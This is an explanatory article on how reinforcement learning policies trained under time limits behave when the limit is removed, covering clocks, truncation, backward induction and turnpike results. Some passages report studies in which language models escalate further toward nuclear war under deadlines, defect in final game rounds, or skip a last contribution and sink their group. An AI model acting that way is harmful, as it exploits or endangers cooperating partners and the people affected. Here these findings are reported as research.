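# Time-limited agents run without a deadline: what policies trained under time limits do when the limit is gone

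## What is a time limit in training, and when does a policy depend on it?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. Researchers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing systems and large language models. Training usually consists of many separate runs, and researchers usually limit the length of each run, in steps for a robot or in tokens (the pieces of text that the model reads and writes) for a language model. A run that reaches the limit stops, whatever the program is doing.

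The trained policy may then run without a time limit. A robot that learned to walk in twenty-second runs, for example, may have to walk all afternoon. The twenty-second limit may still affect its behaviour, depending largely on whether training treated the cutoff as the end of the task, as an interruption with more to come, or as an event to ignore.

### A robot that has to stay upright

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it stays on its feet. In the standard terms set out in OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, the program that controls the robot is the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. The state is a complete description of that world at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. The agent may observe all or only part of the state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks the next action from what it observes, and training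 adjusts this rule. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a rollout is the recorded sequence of an episode.

The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

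A simpler system similar to this robot is a standard test problem, in which a cart slides back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's widely used library of simulated environments, includes this problem. Its documentation page, *Inverted Pendulum*, lists a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright, an end to the episode once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and a default limit of 1,000 steps. The episode ends at that lean because the agent has failed, but the step limit is an arbitrary round number.

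### Real deadlines and limits of convenience

Some tasks have a deadline, after which nothing the agent does counts. A robot in a timed contest, for example, gains nothing by staying upright after time runs out. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a programme of health interventions lasts a fixed period for each patient, so the agent has a known number of decisions to make.

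Many other tasks have no deadline, but trainers cut them into episodes anyway. Without a time limit, an episode would never end for a robot that has learned to balance, and might never end for one that has learned nothing and wanders in circles. Frequent restarts also let the agent start from many different states. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the agent less likely to settle on a policy that suits only a small part of the environment.

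Problems can arise when a policy learns under a deadline and then runs without one. Sometimes the trainer knows about the mismatch, having trained the policy for a timed task and then found another use for it. Often the mismatch is accidental. The task was always endless, but the training code treated each time-limit cutoff as a true end, which trained the agent for a deadline that nobody intended. Pardo and colleagues call this a "common mistake".

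The difference shows up in what the agent adds up. If the time limit is step T and the present step is t, the return under a deadline is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

and the return with no deadline is the same sum without a last term, the count k running on for ever:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} + \dots$$

For the upright robot, every R is 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that never falls has an endless return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Its return up to a deadline n steps away is (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/(1 − 0.99), which is 63.4 with 100 steps left, 9.6 with 10 left, and 1 with 1 left, even though the robot's posture is the same in every case. With 1,000 steps left, the return is less than a hundredth of a point below 100, so a discounting agent at the start of a long episode has almost nothing to gain from knowing about the deadline.

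Pardo and colleagues found this pattern when they trained agents on the pole-balancing task and treated its 1,000-step limit as a real end. An agent given the remaining time as an input quickly learned a value that falls as the end approaches. An agent without that input slowly learned a single constant value, averaged over early and late moments, because it could not tell them apart.

Training code does not always keep the two returns separate. OpenAI's guide notes that programmers often set up an algorithm to maximise the undiscounted return but use a discount factor when estimating value. It can therefore take some work to find out which return shaped a particular policy.

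### Why the best action can depend on the time left

The value can fall as the deadline approaches without changing the best action. If the robot can only stand or fall, standing is best whether 100 steps remain or 1. A deadline can change the best action when some action increases reward now but reduces it later, because the episode may end before the reduction happens.

Suppose, then, that the robot can also lunge. A lunge earns 3 points at once, after which the robot lies on the floor and earns nothing more. To find the best policy under a deadline, one works backwards from the end, a procedure called backward induction. First find the best action for the last step, when no future remains to consider. Knowing what the last step is worth, find the best action for the step before it, and continue back to the start. If Vₙ(s) is the highest value attainable from state s with n steps left,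 then V₀(s) = 0 and

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big]$$

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for action a and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. In words: choose the action with the best total of reward now and discounted value afterwards, remembering that one step fewer will then remain.

With one step left, the upright robot gets 3 for a lunge and 1 for standing, so it should lunge. With two steps left, lunging immediately still gets 3, but standing and then lunging gets 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With three left, standing twice and then lunging gets 4.93. The best policy is to stand until the final step and then lunge. A policy that depends only on the robot's posture can't do this, because the posture is the same when the robot should stand as when it should lunge.

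Without a deadline, n disappears from the equation. After each step the robot again has an endless future in front of it, so the same value function V appears on both sides:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Now the comparison is 3 for a lunge against 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 for standing, and it is the same on every step, so the robot should never lunge. More generally, an endless discounted task always has a best policy that ignores the time, provided that the rules of the environment do not change. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), credit this result to the mathematician Richard Bellman. There may also be best policies that vary with time, but they do no better. A theorem in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that if an agent takes the rule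 a best policy follows at any one step and follows it at every step, the result is also a best policy. (A Markov decision process is the formal model of states, actions and rewards used here.)

Under a deadline, the best policy tends to depend on time mainly near the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, divides the best policy for a fixed number of steps into an early phase that does not depend on time and a late phase that does. For the lunging robot, the late phase lasts one step. If the robot could instead earn a bonus by overheating its motors, and they burned out twenty steps later, the late phase would last at least twenty steps. Someone who watched only the middle of an episode might see no difference between a policy made for a deadline and one made for an endless task.

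A short time limit, however, can change even the first move. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment with three routes out of the starting state. The quickest leads to small rewards and the slower ones to larger rewards. An agent with five steps should take the quick route, for a total reward of 6, because the others give no reward in that time. With no time limit and γ = 0.9, the quick route is worth 16.2 and the best of the others 59.0. An agent that learned the five-step answer and then ran without a limit would lose almost three quarters of the available value by choosing the wrong route on its first move.

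### Termination and time-out

Training code has to handle two kinds of episode ending. A termination is part of the task, such as a robot falling, a player winning, or a program submitting its answer. A time-out, also called truncation, happens when the episode reaches its time limit, even if the robot is still standing and could have continued.

The distinction matters because most algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means they estimate a state's value from the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After a fall, the next state is worth zero because no more reward can come. After a time-out, the code can also use zero, which is called terminal treatment, or it can use the estimated value of the last state, which is called partial-episode bootstrapping. Suppose the robot is still upright when it reaches the limit, and its true value with no time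 limit is 100. Terminal treatment values the final step at 1, the reward for that step alone. Partial-episode bootstrapping with an accurate estimate values it at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Gymnasium now reports the two endings separately. Each time the agent acts, the library returns two true-or-false values, "terminated" and "truncated". Its predecessor, OpenAI's Gym, had for years returned a single signal, "done", for both endings and put the reason in a separate output that many programmers never read. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, handled time-outs correctly. Four pages are a small sample, but they were the ones a beginner would have copied. The developers therefore rejected fixes that would have let old code run unchanged, because its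 owners would have had no reason to correct it.

A real deadline counts as a termination, even though it is also a time limit. *Handling Time Limits* (Farama Foundation) explains that when the limit is part of the task, the agent needs some representation of the remaining time in its observation. The correct treatment depends on what the trainer wants. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that must finish a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing by heading for a crash just beyond the line, because the crash will never happen. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has a reason to drive as if the race continued, so it drives the counted laps somewhat more slowly but avoids the crash.

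### How the limit gets into a policy

A policy can depend on a time limit most directly through a clock, an input that gives the agent the time remaining. Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* documents a Gymnasium add-on that appends the number of steps taken so far to each observation. Elapsed time is enough if the limit is fixed, since the agent can learn when the end comes, but the agent needs the remaining time if the limit varies. A token budget stated in a language model's instructions serves a similar purpose. With such a clock, the robot can learn to stand for 999 steps and lunge on the thousandth.

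A policy that isn't given the time can still estimate it from an implicit clock, which is any feature of the situation that changes steadily during the episode. Pardo and colleagues give the example of forward distance. If a robot always starts from the same place and runs at a steady pace, its position indicates roughly how long it has been running. For a language model, the length of the text so far could serve the same purpose.

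Agents can learn to keep time even without a memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to measure the gap between two flashes on a screen, then wait for an equal time before shifting their gaze to a target. Agents with a memory developed an internal counter, whose activity rose during the gap and fell back during the wait. Agents without a memory learned the task more slowly and performed it less accurately. They moved their gaze along a fixed path after the first flash, so where they were looking indicated how much time had passed. The experiment shows that an agent can make a clock from its own movements, but because these agents were rewarded for keeping time, it does not show how often agents do this when they train under a time limit and are rewarded for something else.

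The remaining possibility is that the policy becomes short-sighted in general, without tracking time. If training treats time-outs as real ends and the agent cannot see them coming, they seem to the agent like random endings that could happen at any step. Pardo and colleagues observe that if an agent spends whole episodes of T steps in the same state, the episode ends there once every T steps. A constant risk of ending has the same effect as heavier discounting. Gazi and colleagues describe the discount factor as the probability that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

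If the upright robot trains in episodes of 100 steps, the discount and the apparent risk of a time-out multiply, so each further step counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the one before. A bootstrapping algorithm then settles on a value of about 50 for standing, half the true value of 100. A lunge worth 60 points would therefore look better than standing, on the first step as much as on the last. If the robot began to lunge early, it would meet fewer time-outs, so the apparent risk would shrink and the estimate would change. Pardo and colleagues stress that this risk depends on how the agent currently behaves. A policy that is short-sighted in this way does not count down to a deadline, so at step 10,000 of a run without limits it would undervalue the future just as much as it did at step 10.

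## What does an agent do when it knows its time is running out?

When a deadline is real, an agent with a clock is often right to behave differently at the end, even if its behaviour looks odd. The lunging robot was an invented example, but Pardo and colleagues built small test problems in which similar behaviour is best. They also found a comparable dive in a standard simulated robot that nobody had designed to show it. Their agents received the remaining time as a single number between −1 and 1, alongside their usual observations.

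### Jumping into a trap on the last step

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can never leave, and it loses 1 point on every further step. The episode ends after T steps.

With T = 3 and no discounting, we can find the best plan by working backwards. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump, since the episode ends before the trap can reduce its reward. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0. Staying earns nothing at once but leaves the agent in A with one step to go, which is worth 1, so it should stay. With three steps left, jumping earns 1 − 2 = −1 and staying is still worth 1, so it should stay again. In general, a jump with n steps left earns 2 − n in total.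 For any T, the best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last.

An agent with no clock and no memory can't follow this plan. All it can do is jump with some fixed probability p each time it finds itself in A. With T = 3, its expected total is

$$p(-1) + p(1-p)(0) + p(1-p)^2(1) = -p^2(2-p)$$

which is negative for any p above zero. The best such an agent can do is never jump, and longer episodes only make jumping worse. Pardo and colleagues say that staying is the best feasible policy without a clock whenever T is more than 1. There is a small exception at T = 2, where the expected total is p(1 − p), so an agent that flips a coin on each step earns 0.25 on average. From T = 3 onwards their statement holds, and the clock is worth exactly one point.

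### Overtaking when time is short

Unlike in the Last Moment problem, actions in Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars have random outcomes. The agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns 1 point if it reaches the exit before the time limit. On each step it can wait or overtake. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, a 10% chance of leaving it where it is, and a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode.

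Without discounting, the value of a position is the chance of reaching the exit in time. Let b be that chance from the current slot and a the chance from one slot further on, both with one fewer step left. Waiting gives a chance of 0.5a + 0.5b, and overtaking gives 0.8a + 0.1b. Overtaking is better when 0.3a > 0.4b, or when moving one slot further on would raise the chance of success by more than a third.

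With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is the better choice because it succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50%. With two steps left, the agent can try again if the first try fails, unless it has crashed. Waiting now and overtaking next, if needed, gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking now gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%, which is lower because overtaking risks a crash. The other rows of this table come from the same backward calculation, which assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every later step.

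| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Chance of success if it waits now | Chance of success if it overtakes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 32% | 51% |
| 3 | 4 | 65% | 68% |
| 3 | 5 | 77% | 76% |
| 9 | 12 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 9 | 13 | 46.4% | 46.3% |

At the starting position, the agent should overtake if it has 12 steps or fewer and wait if it has 13 or more. The choice makes little difference near that threshold but a large one when time is very short. With nine slots and nine steps, an agent that always overtakes gets out 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% for one that always waits.

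In this problem, a crash has no penalty except that the agent loses its remaining chance of success, and that chance shrinks as time runs out. With no time limit and no discounting, the agent would never overtake, because a car that keeps waiting eventually reaches the exit.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent with a clock learned to base its choice on both the distance and the time left. Agents without a clock learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each slot, which varied between training runs with the random seed.

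### A simulated robot's photo finish

The researchers included the trap and the oncoming traffic to make a point about time. Hopper, by contrast, is a standard test task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The robot earns more reward the further it travels, plus a bonus for each time step it stays alive, and the episode terminates if its body drops below a height of 0.7 metres.

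Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents with a limit of 300 steps, a little over two seconds of simulated time. The agent with a clock learned to hop forward efficiently and then, just before step 300, to throw itself forward to get as far as possible before time ran out. It learned this "photo finish", as the researchers call it, reliably across training runs, but agents without a clock did not learn it.

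Like the lunge, the dive helps only at the very end, when the robot has almost no further distance or bonuses to lose. Pardo and colleagues note that the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued, so the policy would not suit a robot that has to keep moving. It is the better policy in a two-second race, because the dive gains distance and any fall would come after the finish.

### Costs that fall after the deadline are free

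The trap and the fall have the same arithmetic. Suppose an action brings a gain g at once and a cost cₖ that arrives k steps later. With n steps left, including the present one, its net worth is

$$g - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \gamma^k c_k$$

As n shrinks, the sum has fewer terms. When n is 1, the sum is empty, so any gain is worth taking, whatever would have happened afterwards. Even if the result is positive, the agent may do better by waiting than by acting immediately, as in the Last Moment problem.

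This also makes it correct to neglect upkeep. Suppose a robot can spend a step cleaning its wheels, which loses it 1 point of reward but earns it an extra 0.05 points on every later step. It needs 20 later steps to recover the lost point, so with fewer than 21 steps left, it should leave its wheels dirty. As with the overheating motors, the behaviour changes well before the end. An observer might see the robot clean its wheels for most of an episode and then stop, even though it is working properly and its surroundings haven't changed.

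A deadline can also make it best to do nothing. In another of Pardo and colleagues' problems, an agent on a small grid has three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still. The agent with a clock learned to walk to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise to stay where it was, since walking would only have lost it points. Stopping early is right here because too little time remains to do anything useful. That justification is missing when a language model wraps up a task with most of its token budget unused.

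In the Queue of Cars, an agent with plenty of time waits, and only one that is running late takes chances. The reward is all or nothing, so arriving one step late is no better than crashing. An agent that would otherwise fail therefore has little to lose by gambling, while one that is comfortably ahead has reason to avoid risk.

Language models may gamble in a similar way when they are losing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of them with a stated deadline. Each action had an escalation score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The median peak score per game for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Anthropic's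 Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 with or without a deadline. These are few games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival. Some of GPT-5.2's change may therefore have come from the scenarios rather than the time limit.

### Defection in the last round

When two agents share a deadline, each also has to consider what the other will do at the end. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested language models on a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever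 the other does.

Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, because each can punish a defection in the next round, but a defection in the last round can't be punished. Over ten rounds against an opponent that cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move, cooperating throughout earns 30 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32, the highest possible score, because the opponent would not retaliate until round 11. Defecting from round 9 onwards earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, and defecting throughout earns only 14. Last-round defection against this opponent is another photo finish, confined to a single step.

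If both players reason backwards, defection spreads to earlier rounds. Each knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens, so cooperating in round 9 can't earn a reward, and both defect then too. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the proof that, when the number of rounds is known, constant defection by both players is the only pair of strategies in which each remains a best reply to the other from every point the game might reach. The late phase therefore takes up the whole game, whereas for a robot alone with its environment it lasts only as long as the delayed penalties do.

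The proof needs strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of the same thing, and so on. They must remain certain even after a long run of cooperation, which the theory rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, slight doubt about any of these points can make cooperation rational in the early rounds. People mostly do cooperate early, and in long games a known end changes their behavior little until the final few rounds.

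A known end makes more difference in short games. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces the results of a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. People who knew they would play exactly four rounds cooperated 21% of the time, compared with 38% for people whose game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which also averages four rounds.

### Language models in the last round

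Affonso told 25 language models how many rounds they would play in ten games of cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, but never cooperated in round 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any stage. Gemini and Claude played against fixed scripts, with only one trial for each combination of game and script, so their exact percentages are uncertain, though Gemini's drop from over half to zero in a single round is hard to attribute to chance.

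Other models ignore the end even when told about it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. In a game of contributions to a shared pot, the models did not defect in the last round, even when it was explicitly identified. They did, however, cooperate more when the game had no fixed length. Teo concludes that these models respond to the general type of game rather than working backwards from its end.

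*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that a drop in the last round does not prove backward reasoning either. In its experiment, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with a probability that the players know in advance. The group reaches the target exactly if every player pays 2 units in every round.

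Alibaba's Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When it played alongside five scripted partners who always paid 2, the group missed the target in almost every game, by that one payment. Skipping the payment was a mistake, because the model had 22 units left after nine rounds and could have paid 2 more and kept 20 for certain. Instead it kept 22 and risked losing them all. Skipping is better on average only if that risk is below one in eleven, and the lowest risk in these games was one in ten. At a risk of 90%, the model gave up a certain 20 units for an average of 2.2.

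Qwen3-235B also skipped its last-round payment as often when the group needed it as when the other players' usual payments would have been enough, so its choice depended on the round number rather than the state of the pool. Huynh and colleagues recorded choices but not reasoning, so they can't say where the habit came from. How often it appeared varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Other models did worse because of it too. In games that mixed Qwen3-235B with a second model, 323 groups missed the target, and the researchers calculated that 92% of them would have reached it if Qwen3-235B had paid its usual 2 units in the last round and every other move had stayed the same.

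## What happens when a policy with a clock is run with no deadline?

Hopper's dive and the last-moment jump are worthwhile only because the episode ends. If such a policy runs on a task with no end, its clock input still needs a value at every step. The operator can hold the clock at its full reading, let it run down and stay at its last reading, restart it whenever it runs out, let it count past zero, or remove it. These choices can make the same policy behave very differently.

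### Five settings for one clock

In the Last Moment problem, the agent can wait safely and earn 0 points, or jump into a trap and earn 1 point. With no deadline, an agent that jumps then loses 1 point on every later step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, those losses total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points when discounted to the time of the jump. Jumping is therefore worth 1 − 9 = −8 points, while waiting forever is worth 0.

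A policy that learned the problem with a limit of 10 steps did best by waiting for nine steps and jumping when the clock read 1. With no deadline, it behaves as follows.

| Clock setting | What the policy does | Return from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 10 | Waits for ever | 0 |
| Runs down to 1 and stays there | Jumps on step 10 | −3.1 |
| Runs down to 1, then restarts at 10 | Jumps on step 10 | −3.1 |
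| Counts past zero | Nothing in training settles it | Unknown |
| Replaced by a random reading from 1 to 10 | Jumps with probability 0.1 on each step | −4.2 |

The figure of −3.1 is the loss of 8 points, discounted over nine steps. When step 10 arrives, the agent loses the full 8.

Some published code uses the second setting. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that learn to follow commands such as earning a given return within a given number of steps. The number falls by one on each step, but the evaluation code keeps it from dropping below 1. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) uses the same rule. If an episode outlasts the commanded time, the agent's input stays at one remaining step until the episode ends.

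In the Last Moment problem, restarting the clock does as much harm as letting it stick, because the agent can't leave the trap. Restarting does less harm when the agent can recover. For example, the robot stops cleaning its wheels when too little time remains for cleaning to be worthwhile. If it trained with a limit of 100 steps and stops cleaning for the last 20, a stuck clock means it never cleans its wheels again, while a restarted clock means it neglects them for only the last 20 steps of every 100.

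Restarting the clock is appropriate when the task runs in cycles. Jacobson, Shimkin and Shwartz (2003), in *Markov Decision Processes with Slow Scale Periodic Decisions*, give the example of a manager who works on one project for a fixed number of steps and may then switch to another. They establish conditions under which a nearly optimal policy uses one fixed rule for most of each cycle and time-dependent rules near the end.

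If the clock counts past zero, the result depends on how the policy stores what it learned. A table with one entry for each clock reading in training has no entries for readings below zero. A neural network will produce an action for any number, but it was not trained on numbers outside the range it received. Pardo and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1. If −1 marks the end, a run ten times as long as a training episode takes the input down to −19.

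### Removing the clock may leave another one

A trained network needs a value for every input, so an operator can't just delete the clock. On a scale from −1 to 1, zero means that half the episode remains, so if the operator sets the clock to zero as a neutral value, the policy behaves as if it were always halfway through the episode. This happens to be safe in the Last Moment problem.

Retraining the policy without the input is more thorough, but it may not be enough. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied simulated robots that learned from demonstrations rather than by trial and error. One task was to pick up a cube a given number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. The robot's memory held 32 frames sampled evenly from the episode so far, each with a time stamp. The demonstrations had a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number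 of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

The policy had learned to use time instead of counting. When Zhang and An multiplied the time stamps by 1.5 and left the frames alone, successes fell from 47 out of 50 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When they halved the stamps, it made extra repetitions. Two five-second pauses, which changed nothing in the scene, reduced successes to 16. Keeping the pauses out of the robot's memory restored its performance.

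The researchers then trained a policy from scratch without time stamps. Under the same pauses, it still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes, and in 14 of 50 on a second task. Frames recorded during a pause still took up places in the evenly sampled memory, so the memory still reflected how much time had passed. The researchers then changed what the memory recorded so that a stretch in which the scene returned to an earlier state no longer took up space. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

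### A constant clock on a walking robot

Holding the clock constant has also worked on a real robot. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulated six-second episodes. The policy received the position of a target 1 to 5 metres away and the time left to reach it. It earned its main reward for being close to the target during the last second.

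To make the robot walk continuously, the researchers kept the target 3 metres ahead of it and fixed the time input at a constant. In simulation it walked 100 metres this way, although it had never trained for continuous walking. At 1 metre per second, a typical speed in its training, that distance takes nearly as long as 17 training episodes. A large constant produced a slow, safe gait, and a smaller one produced a faster gait. The researchers could also drive the real robot this way with a joystick, whose direction set the target and whose tilt set the time remaining.

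### What a full clock gets wrong

A policy with its clock held at T always acts as if T steps remain, so it never starts anything that takes longer than T to pay off. Suppose the agent in Pardo and colleagues' grid problem, which loses 1 point per move, stands four moves from the 50-point goal on a larger grid, with its clock held at 3. With γ = 0.9 and no deadline, walking to the goal is worth 33 points after discounting. But the agent stands still forever, because it acts as if it has only three steps, in which it would lose points without reaching the goal. If the 20-point goal is two moves away, the agent goes there instead, for a discounted return of 16 points.

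The agent can also postpone an action forever. Suppose a prize starts at 1 point, grows by 1 point per step, and can be collected once. With a deadline and no discounting, the best plan is to collect it on the last step. If the agent's clock is held at full, there is always a later step to wait for, so it never collects the prize.

Discounting solves the problem in this case. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step changes the value of a prize from x to 0.9(x + 1), so waiting is better only when x is below 9. An agent whose clock is held at 2 or more therefore collects the prize when it reaches 9 points, which is also the best policy with no deadline.

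In Rudin and colleagues' experiments, discounting led the policy to wait until the last moment and then run. The main reward came at a fixed time, but the penalties for effort came whenever the robot walked, and discounting made later penalties count for less. The researchers added a penalty for standing nearly still more than half a metre from the target. Without it, a robot with its clock held at six seconds might never have set off.

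Holding the clock at its full value also causes a problem for a trained network. If every training episode has the same limit, the clock is full only on the first step, when the agent is in a starting state. A Hopper with its clock held at 300 would see a full clock in mid-hop, which never happened in training. The walking robot's training covered many combinations of distance and time remaining, so this was less of a problem for it. For other policies, a reading from the middle of the range may be safer than the full one, provided that it leaves enough time for the task.

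### How much can a full clock lose?

If a policy is exactly optimal at each clock reading, running it with a full clock can do worse than the best endless policy by only a limited amount. This limit requires discounting, and rewards and rules that do not change with time. Let Rmax be the size of the largest possible reward or penalty on one step, and let n be the reading at which the clock stays.

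Start with the difference between the two values. As before, Vₙ is the best value attainable with n steps left, and let V* be the best value with no deadline. After taking one action, the agent with n steps left has n − 1 to go. Over those steps it can earn the same rewards as an endless agent. Everything later is worth at most Rmax per step, discounted by at least n − 1 steps, so

$$|V^*(s) - V_{n-1}(s)| \le \gamma^{n-1}(R_{max} + \gamma R_{max} + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^{n-1} R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

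The agent scores each action by its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Using the wrong value for the next state therefore changes each score by at most

$$\delta = \frac{\gamma^{n} R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, the best action scores δ too low and a poorer one scores δ too high, so the agent picks an action that is worse by up to 2δ. It may do so on every step. Adding up those losses, with discounting, gives

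$$\text{total loss} \le 2\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma^n R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

No policy can earn more than Rmax/(1 − γ). To keep the loss below 1% of that amount, the clock must stay at or above 73 when γ = 0.9, 986 when γ = 0.99, and about 12,200 when γ = 0.999. A common setting in simulated robotics, 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, just meets this requirement.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. In the Last Moment problem, a clock held at 2 gives the best endless policy. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) calls a planning horizon sufficient if it and every longer one keep the loss below a chosen amount. By that definition, two steps are sufficient here, although the bound requires 73 for a 1% guarantee. For a class of problems in which an agent pays costs until it reaches a target, *Stochastic control up to a hitting time*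 (2008) derives a bound on the loss that is no larger than its bound on the difference between the two values, so repeating the choice forever does not weaken the guarantee.

The bound is useless when n is small. Even the worst policy loses at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ) compared with the best, and the bound exceeds that amount until n reaches 22 with γ = 0.9 or 459 with γ = 0.99. It therefore guarantees nothing for the 300-step Hopper at γ = 0.99, or for the agent that needs four steps to reach its goal but whose clock always reads three. Without discounting, the formula divides by zero, and in the growing-prize example an agent can wait forever however high its clock reads.

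Even a small bound limits only the discounted loss. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its undiscounted value, so someone who cares about that reward as much as the next one can't rely on the bound.

### Turnpike theorems

If there are finitely many states and actions, a long enough horizon can remove the loss. In *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, Shapiro (1968) proved that for a discounted problem with a sufficiently distant deadline, the best first action is also a best action with no deadline, and gave an upper bound on how distant the deadline must be.

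The best action beats the next best by some definite amount, so errors in the scores can't change the choice once they are too small to close that gap. In the Last Moment problem, waiting beats jumping by 8 points, so an error of less than 4 points in each score is harmless. The formula for δ guarantees errors this small from n = 9 onwards.

The name "turnpike" comes from economics and refers to a fast toll road. On a long journey, a driver takes the turnpike even if it adds some distance at either end, and leaves it only near the destination. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishery in which the controller sets the fishing rate. The best plan brings the fish population to an ideal density, holds it there, and departs from it shortly before the end. The density it holds is the same for different starting densities and deadlines.

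Under their equations, the controller fishes at the maximum rate in the final phase, because fish left in the water after the deadline have no value. If the fishery stayed open and the clock always showed enough time left, the controller would hold the density at 2.75 and gain about 5.1 units per unit of time. With the clock stuck at zero, it would fish the density down to about 1, keep it there, and lose 1 unit per unit of time. A policy can therefore perform well through the long middle of every training episode and still fail badly if its clock sticks at zero.

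### Planning again before the plan runs out

Engineers often use the equivalent of a full clock on purpose. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller finds the best plan for a fixed number of steps, carries out only the beginning, observes the new situation and plans again for the same number of steps. Because it never reaches the end of a plan, it never makes the final dive. As Faulwasser and Grüne explain, this approximates the solution to a long or endless problem too hard to solve directly, and the repeated planning also corrects for disturbances.

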